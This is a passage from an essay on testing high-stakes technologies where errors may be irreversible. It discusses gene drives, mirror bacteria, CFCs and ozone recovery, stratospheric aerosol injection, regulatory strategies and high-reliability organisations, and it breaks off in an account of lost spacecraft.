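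Some newer treatments are living organisms, such as an experimental cancer vaccine made from engineered *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause food poisoning. Emens and colleagues describe a woman with cervical cancer who received her last dose in early 2013. In July 2015 doctors found the engineered bacteria in her blood. They had apparently survived for more than two years on an implanted medical device. She died of her cancer the next month, and American regulators suspended four trials. The developers then excluded patients with certain implants and added six months of antibiotics after the last dose.

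Investigators control how much of an ordinary drug exists. This vaccine survived after they stopped giving it, though only in one patient, and it was still vulnerable to antibiotics.

### Gene drives

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring. Some occur naturally, and since the 2010s scientists have built others with gene-editing tools. A drive that made female mosquitoes infertile could shrink the populations that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. As Wildavsky would have pointed out, delaying such a drive could therefore mean more deaths.

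As members of a National Academies committee on gene drives, Kaebnick, Heitman and colleagues explain in *Technology Governance* (2016) that its report supported research but not a quick release. It recommended a phased path:

1. Scientists plan the research and decide what evidence would justify each later step.
2. They study the drive in laboratories and cages.
3. They carry out confined or small trials in the field.
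4. They release the organisms in stages over larger areas.
5. They monitor the environment afterwards.

Before any release, researchers would also have to assess the ecological risks and consult the people who live nearby. Kaebnick and colleagues give the example of a drive to remove invasive mice from an island. The drive might spread to related species or to mice on the mainland, where they belong, and other animals on the island might have come to rely on the mice for food. The report set no fixed limit on such risks. Kaebnick and colleagues expected limits to emerge case by case, and thought the process would almost certainly stop some proposals. This approach is more flexible than a ban, but whoever is in charge at the time has to make the hardest decision, which is how much evidence is enough for the first release.

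### Why a small release may not stay small

Suppose a drive costs its carriers nothing, always copies itself, and starts with 1 per cent of the copies of a gene in a population that mates at random. An offspring passes on the ordinary version only if it inherited that version from both parents, so the ordinary share is squared in each generation. After *n* generations the drive's share is

1 − 0.99^(2ⁿ)

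which is 47 per cent after six generations and 99 per cent after nine. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1 per cent.

If the drive instead starts with one copy in a million, the release is ten thousand times smaller, but the drive reaches any given level only about thirteen generations later, or roughly a year for a malaria mosquito. Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown in small doses assumes that the experimenter decides the dose, but with a drive like this, a cautious release mostly just delays the drive's spread.

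Real drives are less efficient. Many harm their carriers, targets can evolve resistance, and a handful of released insects may die before they breed. But in 2018 Charleston Noble and colleagues modelled drives with such weaknesses and found that even a small release would probably spread the drive to most neighbouring populations that exchanged a few migrants. Kevin Esvelt, a co-author and one of the scientists who first proposed these drives, had become much more cautious about field trials.

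Something similar happened in 1995, when Australian scientists were testing a virus that kills rabbits, a serious pest there, in quarantined pens on Wardang Island, a few kilometres off South Australia. In October the virus reached the mainland, probably on flies, and within weeks it was killing rabbits hundreds of kilometres away. The scientists had done much of what a staged plan requires by choosing an island, building pens and watching closely. They learned of the escape quickly, but by then they could no longer contain the virus. The harm was limited because the virus killed only rabbits and the government had been considering a release anyway. Two years later New Zealand refused permission to import the virus, but farmers smuggled it in.

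### Drives designed to fade

Several designs are meant to restore the experimenter's control. A split drive has its parts in separate places in the genome. One part spreads only by ordinary inheritance, so the drive weakens as that part becomes rarer. A daisy-chain drive has several parts, each of which helps the next to spread. Nothing helps the first part spread, so it gradually disappears, followed by the others. A threshold drive spreads only if it starts above a certain share of the population, so a few migrants should not be able to establish it elsewhere.

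A fading drive would make the first field trial much more like a drug trial, because the effect should end some time after people stop releasing the animals. But a fading drive would also need larger or repeated releases, which makes it more expensive and less useful across a continent. An experiment with this safer version is only a partial test of a drive that doesn't fade. It can show how the animals mate, travel and affect their predators, but not what happens when the drive can keep spreading.

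Scientists have made substantial progress in the stages of testing they can reverse. In large indoor cages in Italy, a gene drive wiped out populations of malaria mosquitoes within a year. In 2025, a team working in a secure laboratory in Tanzania reported that its modified mosquitoes blocked malaria parasites taken from infected local children. The team also reported that the modification could spread like a gene drive when the scientists supplied the missing part of the drive.

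Field work has been slower, and at the start of 2026 engineered gene drives were still at the laboratory stage. Target Malaria, an international research project, released sterile male mosquitoes without a drive in a village in Burkina Faso in 2019. In August 2025 it released a second strain, also without a drive, that has mostly male offspring. Eleven days later the government ordered the project to stop all its work in the country. Because these mosquitoes had no drive, their modification should die out by itself, so the order could still take full effect. Mosquitoes with a self-sustaining drive would have gone on breeding, and could have crossed into countries whose governments had never agreed to the trial.

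### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA. Some of these may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

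In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microscopic predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. The scientists thought that, in the worst case, it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world, and nobody would be able to remove it from the environment.

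"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and gave this as one reason to act early. Woodhouse and Hamlett (1992), in *Decision Making About Biotechnology*, drew on Collingridge to argue for correcting biotechnology early, and in 2024 no company or hospital yet depended on mirror cells. Kate Adamala, one of the article's main authors, had been trying to build a mirror cell herself and gave up the work.

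The other reason is that testing a mirror bacterium could itself cause the harm scientists fear. In the recombinant DNA case, scientists paused, then made the suspected organisms in sealed laboratories and found them mostly harmless. To run the same worst-case experiment on mirror life, they would have to make a living mirror bacterium. The smallest possible trial is a single cell that can reproduce, and if the fears are correct, one escape might be enough. Scientists could try to make the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, as they did with weakened *E. coli*. But once they had shown that a mirror cell could live, and how to make it, somebody else could make one without the safeguard.

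Critics of the warning argue that a mirror bacterium might starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. The article's reply is that some nutrients are the same in both forms. Critics also point out that immune systems have some defences that don't depend on handedness. Their main worry is that fear of an organism that is still a long way off will hold back useful work on mirror molecules. The article tries to meet this concern by proposing no limits on the molecules themselves.

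Researchers can settle part of this dispute without making a living organism. They can expose immune cells to mirror-image proteins and sugars, for example, and see how strongly the cells react. A strong reaction would count against the worst predictions. But these experiments test only parts of an organism, and the TGN1412 tests show that a reassuring result in a dish can mislead. Researchers would need a great deal of such evidence to justify making the organism, especially since most of the medical benefits would come from the molecules.

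Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where mirror-life research should stop. They broadly agreed that nobody should make a mirror cell, but disagreed about earlier steps. The hardest case was a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins. It could make mirror-image drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited mirror life among its reasons for moving its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight.

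### Containment, reversibility and feedback

| Trial | Containment | Reversibility | Speed of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in weakened bacteria | Sealed rooms, and bacteria that die outside them | Staff can destroy the cultures | Days to weeks |
| A new drug | Harm stays with the people who take it | Dosing can stop, but injuries may be permanent | About an hour for TGN1412, three months for fialuridine |
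| Self-limiting gene drive | Good in cages, partial outdoors | Should fade after releases stop | Months to years |
| Self-sustaining gene drive | Good in cages, poor outdoors | Doubtful after release | Months to years |
| Mirror bacterium | Only as good as the laboratory | Possibly none after an escape | None from a whole organism until somebody makes one |

Fast feedback is useful only while people can still act on it. The Australian scientists knew within weeks that the rabbit virus had escaped, but it was already too late to contain it. The fialuridine researchers took far longer to discover the damage to their patients' livers, yet they could still stop the drug before thousands of people received it.

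However, people can sometimes correct problems caused by an organism that spreads. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can pass from vaccinated children to others. Where few people are immune, it occasionally circulates long enough to regain its strength and cause paralysis. In recent years, such strains have paralysed more people than wild polio. Health workers can stop these outbreaks with further vaccination, and since 2021 they have used a redesigned vaccine against one type of polio, containing a virus that is less likely to regain its strength. They could do this because they already had decades of experience with polio, a way to detect the strains and a vaccine that protected against them.

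## Can technologies that act on the whole atmosphere be tested?

Researchers can test parts of a technology that acts on the whole atmosphere on a small scale, but some of its most important effects appear only when enough material has spread around the world. The use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) was an accidental trial on that scale. People noticed the damage in time and stopped most of it, and their success is the best evidence that a global error can be corrected. Stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet with reflective particles, would be a deliberate trial on the same scale, and its results would be harder to interpret.

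### A safe chemical

In the 1920s refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, and his colleagues developed CFCs to replace these gases. In 1930 he inhaled some of the new gas in front of American chemists and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later put CFCs into spray cans, foams and air conditioners.

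Midgley was right about both dangers he tested for. CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe to breathe but also means that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that they circulate for decades before reaching the upper stratosphere. Ultraviolet light splits them there and frees chlorine, which destroys one ozone molecule after another.

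In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone, before anyone had observed a loss. A year earlier James Lovelock, who had found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic with a detector he had invented, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. By the early 1980s models predicted only a modest loss of ozone, many decades away.

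In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their Halley station was thinning sharply every spring. NASA's satellites had also recorded the low readings, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. Between 1979 and 1985, the lowest value over Antarctica fell from 194 to 124 Dobson units, a measure of the ozone overhead. The models had not predicted this loss because they left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds in the polar stratosphere, which turn chlorine into a more destructive form. The theory had correctly identified chlorine as the cause of ozone loss, but it was badly wrong about where and how fast the loss would occur.

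Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before they had proof that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. That same season, research aircraft flying from Chile into the hole found that ozone dropped sharply wherever chlorine monoxide, a product of the suspected reaction, increased. In 1990 governments decided to end production altogether, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* reports that Mostafa Tolba, the UN official who helped negotiate the treaty, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement. Modest early cuts gave governments the confidence to accept larger ones, and a fund helped poorer countries comply.

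### How long the repair takes

Countries have since phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned chemicals. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the official scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. Recovery over the Antarctic may come later than that. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a date in the 2070s in its account of the November 2026 report by the American agencies NASA and NOAA. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

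One reason for delay is that the treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals used as raw material for other products. Negotiators allowed this because they expected the chemicals to leak very little and to go out of use. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study that found that this use rose 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent of the material escapes, compared with the 0.5 per cent once assumed. At current rates, the leaks could set recovery back about seven years.

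The fix for ozone depletion also created a new problem. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete ozone but can warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut these as well. According to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026), the agreement would avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100 if countries carry it out fully.

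One cycle of trial and error, from Midgley's candle demonstration to the expected recovery of the ozone layer, will have taken about 140 years. That is slow, but it is still a correction, and it counts against the claim that people cannot learn from a global mistake.

### How much of it was luck?

The damage grew slowly. Paul Newman's team at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production had kept rising by 3 per cent a year, and about two-thirds of the planet's ozone was gone by 2065. That catastrophe would have arrived some eighty years after the ozone hole was discovered at Halley. The first severe losses were also over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives.

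Scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer and trace its cause. The Halley research station in Antarctica had recorded ozone levels since the 1950s, which gave them a baseline, and aircraft could fly to where chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone. Monitoring later helped enforce the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the treaty had banned, were rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon after the authorities acted.

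The CFC industry was small enough to negotiate with. A couple of dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Substitutes could be developed for most uses, so nobody had to give up refrigerators. Collingridge's dilemma was therefore milder for CFCs than for cars or power stations.

This was partly due to skill, since governments built the monitoring and the treaty and acted on incomplete evidence. But nobody had chosen chlorine with the ozone layer in mind. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed similar compounds based on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. He thought there could then have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists understood what was happening. People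 might have survived that too, but they would have had much less time to respond. The case suggests that people can correct a global error when it happens to develop slowly, which is not something they control.

### Signal and noise

Even now, scientists can learn little from one year's ozone hole about whether the treaty is working. In 2025 the hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and WMO (2026) reports that the peak mass of missing ozone that year was more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. In 2026 the hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The amount of chlorine had hardly changed, but an unusually strong ring of cold wind around Antarctica kept the destruction going. Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of the banned chemicals had been as high as in 2000. Scientists need many years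 of measurements to separate the slow effect of the chemicals from the effect of the weather.

The same problem would affect any test of aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide, or some other material, about 20 kilometres up. Sulphur dioxide would turn into droplets of sulphuric acid that reflect a little sunlight back into space. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep releasing more. Volcanoes have shown that this method can cool the planet. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, and the world cooled by about 0.5 °C the next year.

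The 2022 ozone assessment estimated that cooling the planet by about 1 °C would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. If the effect is roughly proportional, one million tonnes a year would cool it by about 0.1 °C, and the average temperature often changes by at least that much from one year to the next. An experiment that released one kilogram every year would cool the Earth by about a ten-billionth of a degree.

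Researchers can still learn from releasing a kilogram of particles from a balloon, flying back through the plume and measuring how large the particles are and how they react with the surrounding air. These processes happen over metres and hours, so researchers can study them without changing the climate.

### Can a partial programme test the climate?

In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock, whose work on nuclear winter was discussed earlier, argued with three colleagues that nobody could test aerosol injection without carrying it out in full. The first of their two reasons was that droplets grow differently in air that already contains a cloud of them. New sulphur tends to collect on the existing droplets and make them bigger, and bigger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight. An experiment in clean air cannot measure the size of this effect, and a cloud thick enough to measure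 it in would spread beyond the test area.

Their other reason was that ordinary weather would hide the effects of a small test. The eruptions of Kasatochi in 2008 and Sarychev in 2009 released about 1.5 and 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and nobody could distinguish either eruption's effect on the climate from ordinary weather. Robock and his co-authors thought a clear signal would require a large programme lasting about a decade. They considered releasing 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, equal to a Pinatubo eruption every four years. In their simulations, this weakened the summer rains in Africa and Asia, which could affect the food and water of more than two billion people. If harvests failed during the test, it would be hard to establish whether the test was the cause.

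MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, set out to check this claim with numbers. They used a climate model and dimmed the Sun in it by a small amount, on and off in regular cycles, since a repeating pattern is easier to pick out than a steady change. They measured the strength of a test in watts per square metre, the amount of solar heating it removes. Cancelling the effect of doubled carbon dioxide would take about 3.7. The typical error in the measured response, as a fraction of the response itself, is

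error = 1 / (s × u × √N)

where u is the strength of the test, N is its length in years and s measures how clearly the quantity of interest stands out from natural variation. In their model s was 0.83 for global temperature but only 0.27 for rainfall over India. Because of the square root, a test at half the strength takes four times as long.

The table applies the formula to a typical error of 25 per cent. It holds only for tests longer than the four-year cycle used.

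| Quantity | Years needed at 1 watt per square metre | Years needed at 3.7 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 23 | less than 4 |
| Rainfall over all land | 37 | less than 4 |
| Temperature over India | 147 | 11 |
| Rainfall over India | 220 | 16 |

In the weaker test, measuring the change in Indian rainfall with a 50 per cent error would take about 50 years. For most places on Earth, even detecting a change in local temperature would take more than 50 years.

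MacMynowski and colleagues were more hopeful about ruling out bad surprises. They calculated that a ten-year test at 0.4 watts, about a tenth of full strength, could give 90 per cent confidence that the planet's temperature response was no more than 1.5 °C larger than estimated. This limit is useful because people worry most about the extreme cases, but it is loose. If the estimate were 2 °C, the true response could still be nearly 3.5 °C. The limit also leaves out any effect that takes longer than the test to appear, such as a change in ocean currents.

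The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The later calculation shows that Robock's claim was too strong for global temperature, but the monsoon figures mostly support him, since even a full-strength programme would need 16 years to give a moderately accurate answer. MacMynowski and colleagues also admit that a test strong enough to detect globally amounts to a small deployment. They dimmed the Sun in their model, which leaves out the growth of the droplets, so they did not answer Robock's first reason.

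To get around this problem, Robock, MacMartin (formerly MacMynowski) and colleagues proposed in *Studying geoengineering with natural and anthropogenic analogs* (2013) learning from volcanic eruptions and from ship tracks, the bright streaks of cloud that form in ships' exhaust. Volcanoes provide a large dose without anyone having to decide to release it. But they are an imperfect guide to rainfall, because land cools faster than the sea, so a short shock disturbs the monsoon much more than a slow change does. In the 2011 model, Indian rainfall changed up to seven times as much per degree of global cooling in a two-year cycle as it did over the long term. The weak Asian monsoon after Pinatubo may therefore exaggerate the harm from a steady programme.

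A programme would also affect the ozone layer. Sulphuric acid droplets provide surfaces for the same kind of chlorine reactions as polar clouds do, and leftover chlorine will remain in the stratosphere for decades. The 2022 assessment found that cooling the planet by 0.5 °C over twenty years could return October ozone over Antarctica to about its 1990 level. Jörimann, Sukhodolov and colleagues (2026), in *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects in the CCMI-2022 stratospheric aerosol injection scenario*, also list changes in regional temperature and rainfall among the possible side effects.

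### Stopping suddenly

When a trial goes wrong, the safest response is usually to end it. But ending a large aerosol programme abruptly could do more harm than the programme itself, because the particles would be gone within a year or two, while the carbon dioxide whose warming they had offset would remain for centuries.

Suppose a programme is offsetting 1 °C of warming when it stops, and two-thirds of that warming returns in the first ten years. Greenhouse gases are already warming the world by about a quarter of a degree per decade. The world would then warm by roughly 0.9 °C in ten years, more than three times the present rate, leaving farmers and wildlife little time to adjust. Similarly, New Brunswick's foresters could not safely stop spraying against the spruce budworm.

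Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that people exaggerate this danger. After an interruption, countries would have some months to restart the programme before much warming returned, and several could keep spare aircraft ready. If a harmful side effect were found, the programme could also be phased out over decades. These arguments work well for an accident or an attack on one airfield, but they are weaker if a war or an economic collapse disables all the countries involved, or if governments discover a side effect too serious to tolerate for decades.

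A programme that offset only a tenth of a degree of warming could stop at any time with little consequence, so it is sensible to start small and grow slowly. But this doesn't give researchers a safe stage at which to learn how the programme affects the monsoon. While the programme is small enough to stop easily, its regional effects can't be distinguished from natural variability, and by the time they are clear, stopping may cause a great deal of warming.

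### Experiments, companies and rules

Even very small experiments have met strong opposition. Harvard researchers planned to release up to two kilograms of material from a balloon and study the plume. In 2021 they cancelled a flight in Sweden, meant only to check the equipment, after objections from the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. They gave up the project in 2024. The physical risk was negligible, but opponents objected mainly to where the research might lead and to the possibility that governments would use it as an excuse to burn more fossil fuel.

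In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. In one, a balloon would carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere and back, without releasing any, to show how the dust ages there.

Companies have been less patient. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide since 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Mexico announced a ban after the company's first launches there, and the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from it in April 2025. The balloons carry far too little sulphur dioxide to affect the climate, and scientists learn very little from the launches. Stardust, a more ambitious Israeli-American company that has designed its own particle, raised $60 million in October 2025 and said it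 hoped to begin tests in 2026 that would keep the particles inside a high-flying aircraft. As a private company, Stardust has an interest in finding that its particle works, so outsiders would need to see all of its data.

No treaty deals specifically with aerosol injection. In 2010 the members of the UN biodiversity convention asked governments not to allow climate engineering that might affect biodiversity, except in small, controlled studies. The request is not binding, and the United States is not a member. In 2024 governments at the UN Environment Assembly failed to agree even to set up a group of experts. Some American states have banned the practice, including Tennessee in 2024 and Florida, which in 2025 made it a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Such laws can stop a local balloon launch, but they cannot keep out particles that another country releases.

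The ozone treaty may fill part of the gap, since its scientists already study anything that threatens the stratosphere. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the effects of aerosol injection among the subjects of the new assessment. But NASA's Aura satellite, which has measured stratospheric chemistry since 2004, is near the end of its life, and no confirmed mission will replace its daily, near-global measurements at different heights. Without them, scientists would find it harder to measure the ozone layer's recovery or to work out how injected particles were affecting it.

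## What can take the place of repeated trials?

People who must avoid even one serious failure can limit the damage an error could do, test parts of the hazard, study a few events very closely, or rely on theory and on what has already happened in nature. Each of these methods has worked in some cases, but they depend on somebody thinking of the right danger or on earlier failures that people survived.

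### The five strategies

Morone and Woodhouse found their five strategies in how American regulators had handled chemicals, reactors, recombinant DNA and threats to the atmosphere. Together the strategies form a procedure that regulators could follow for almost any risky technology, although nobody had designed them as a system.

Regulators begin by protecting people against the worst outcome, before anyone knows how likely it is. They can step in at several points between an error and a catastrophe.

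| What regulators do | Example |
|---|---|
| Ban the activity | No releases of altered organisms outdoors |
| Limit how much of it happens | A cap on production of ozone-depleting chemicals |
| Stop an error from causing an accident | Emergency cooling for a leaking reactor |
| Contain the accident | A strong building around a small reactor |
| Reduce the harm afterwards | Iodine pills for people near a damaged reactor |

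A ban gives up all the benefits of a technology, and measures taken after an accident usually leave much of the harm in place. Regulators therefore tend to combine measures that fall between these two.

They also have to decide how strict the protection should be, and Morone and Woodhouse advise erring on the side of caution. The designers of early American reactors planned containment buildings for the worst accident they considered credible, instead of the most likely one. Caution can go too far, though. The Delaney Clause, an American law, banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals, however small the dose. As chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces, they found something suspect in virtually every food, and regulators rarely applied the law.

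With some protection in place, regulators can test the risk under controlled conditions and learn from experience. Morone and Woodhouse think regulators are worst at learning from experience, because they usually wait for an error and then react. Regulators should decide beforehand who will collect reports of mistakes, who will pick out the important ones and who can order a change.

Regulators also need to set priorities, because they cannot examine every hazard at once, but a ranking based on calculated risks can be wrong for the same reasons as the calculations. Morone and Woodhouse cite estimates that highway safety programmes cost about $140,000 per life saved, and equipment to remove hydrogen from reactor buildings $3 billion, some 20,000 times as much. Those figures favour spending on roads, but the reactor figure depends on how likely analysts thought an accident was, and in 2011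 hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings at Fukushima.

### Tightening and loosening

As the evidence improves, regulators strengthen or relax the original precautions. They relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA after scientists had tried and mostly failed to make a dangerous organism. They strengthened the precautions for nuclear reactors. By the mid-1960s companies were building much larger reactors, and nobody could guarantee that a containment building would hold if the core melted. Regulators began to rely on preventing a meltdown, which meant anticipating every malfunction that could lead to one. They could always think of another, so they kept adding precautions.

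In 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to define how safe a nuclear reactor had to be. It proposed that reactor accidents add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant, and no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of dying of cancer for people within fifty miles. Critics pointed out that the cancer limit would allow about three deaths per reactor per year, or 13,500 over thirty years from 150 reactors. Supporters of nuclear power would have objected to a stricter limit, because people accept larger risks from other technologies.

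Regulators also had no reliable way to tell whether a reactor met the goal. Serious accidents were too rare to count, and the calculated risks were too uncertain. Morone and Woodhouse found that the goal had made no difference to the argument over reactor safety. Their own procedure has a similar weakness. It can help regulators decide which way to move after a clear test result, but it gives them little help in deciding when to stop.

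### Where the procedure fails

The procedure works best when people can both contain a hazard and test it, as they could with recombinant DNA. Threats to the whole atmosphere are hard to test and impossible to contain, so governments have to ban the activity, limit it or cope with the results. In the 1970s the United States acted against aerosol sprays and supersonic airliners, which people could easily do without, and left refrigerants for later. When Morone and Woodhouse wrote in 1988, no country had done more about global warming than study it.

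They suggested looking for ways around such uncertainties. For example, reducing greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide might cost less and provide more time. Engineers might design reactors that shut down and cool themselves even if every control system failed, so regulators would have fewer malfunctions to anticipate.

If the main problem is slow feedback, people can try several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project could not wait to find out which method of enriching uranium worked best, so it pursued several together. This saves time, but it would be a bad way to handle a technology if any one trial might be catastrophic.

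Protection also cannot begin until somebody suspects a danger. Manufacturers sold CFCs for more than forty years before anyone warned about the ozone layer, so none of the five strategies could have helped during that time.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini and other researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that had to work almost without serious error, including the US Navy's aircraft carriers and the American air traffic control system. They called these high-reliability organisations.

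A large carrier had about 6,000 people on board and could land an aircraft roughly once a minute on a short, moving deck. Many of the crew were barely twenty, and almost all of them would be replaced within three or four years. The crew usually followed rank and written procedure, but when flying became intense, whoever knew most about the task made the decisions, and even a very junior sailor could stop a landing by signalling a danger. Several people watched each aircraft and checked one another's work.

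Officers also rewarded people who admitted mistakes. On the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day officers commended the sailor at a ceremony.

Air traffic controllers had similar habits. When one controller's screen became crowded, colleagues gathered to look for conflicts that the controller might miss. American controllers now handle about 45,000 flights a day, and collisions between airliners are extremely rare.

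But these organisations had already failed many times. The US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in accidents in 1954, but only 39 in 1996. In between, the Navy rebuilt its carriers with angled decks, standardised its training and suffered several major fires, including one on the *Forrestal* in 1967 that killed 134 people. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, which led Congress to create the Federal Aviation Administration and pay for much wider radar coverage. The Berkeley researchers therefore observed how skilled people keep a familiar technology safe, but did not show that the same habits would have made it safe when it was new.

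Morone and Woodhouse call air traffic control an exception and "not a model that can be applied generally". Controllers have nearly complete information about a limited set of possible errors, but the first users of a new technology lack such information.

Even a mature system can deteriorate. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Investigators found existing records from just over three years of 85 dangerously close encounters between helicopters and airliners there, but nobody had acted on the pattern.

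*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes many close calls in the American nuclear forces, which had to avoid even a first serious failure. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. People who admire high-reliability organisations can cite the officer's action as support, but Sagan mainly argued that the extra alarm had itself created the danger.

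### Imagination, stories and simulation

In *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, the organisational psychologist Karl Weick (1987) proposed imagination, other people's experience, stories and simulation as substitutes for trial and error when errors would be too dangerous. He thought many accidents happen because a system can go wrong in more ways than the people running it can imagine. If colleagues talk often and tell one another about past mistakes, each can recognise more kinds of trouble.

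The Apollo programme shows how simulation can let people learn from a mistake without doing harm. About two weeks before the first Moon landing, instructors gave the flight controllers a computer alarm during a practice descent. The controllers called off the simulated landing and learned afterwards that they could safely have continued. The flight director then had his staff write down the correct response to every such alarm. On 20 July 1969 similar alarms sounded as Apollo 11 descended, and within seconds the controllers told the crew to go on.

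A simulator can reproduce only what its designers have thought of. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the instruments showed the water level rising while the pressure fell. These readings misled the operators, who had trained on a simulator that could not show that combination.

### Learning from one case or none

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways an organisation can learn when it has too little experience to learn in the usual way, such as an army that seldom fights. It can examine a single event in detail and from several points of view, or it can work out what might easily have happened instead. After a near collision, for example, investigators can ask what would have happened if one pilot had looked up two seconds later.

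As accidents become rarer, airlines need ways to learn from single events. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1 rev2* (2022) recommends treating an unusual event as a detailed story rather than as one data point. The Comet inquiry did this with great success, although one wreck would have had almost no statistical value.

A single event can also support more than one lesson. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a Boeing 737 that ran off a short runway and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had approached steeply and fast, which had worked before. Investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. Someone could have taken each earlier successful fast landing as proof that the technique was safe or as a warning that it left no margin.

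March and colleagues warn that close study doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. They call learning reliable when everyone in an organisation shares the same account, and valid when that account is true. The lithium explanation of Castle Bravo seems to have been reliable for seventy years without being valid. People who can't repeat a trial may never discover such a mistake.

### Two lost spacecraft

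Space missions are a good place to look for ways to succeed without repeated trials, because engineers can rarely reach a spacecraft to repair it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses two lost missions to show how hard this is. He writes mainly about the dangers of AI, but his discussion of spacecraft can be considered separately.

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976 for a planned ninety-day mission and was still working six years later. Engineers could change its software by radio. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to protect the ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the data that kept the antenna pointed at the Earth. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and engineers never regained contact.

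Yudkowsky concludes that a repair mechanism does not make a distant machine as fixable as one that people can walk over to, since an error in the mechanism itself brings back the original problem. That is true, but such a mechanism can still be extremely valuable. In November 2023, a damaged memory chip left Voyager 1, more than 24 billion kilometres away, sending unreadable data. The spacecraft could still receive commands, so engineers moved the affected software to other parts of the memory, and by April 2024 they could read the data again.

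Mars Observer cost $813 million and disappeared in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Controllers had switched off its transmitter to protect it from the shock of valves opening while the spacecraft pressurised its fuel tanks, and they never regained contact. Investigators could not prove the cause, but they thought the most likely explanation was that oxidiser had leaked through valves during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes, and burst a line when it met the fuel during pressurisation.

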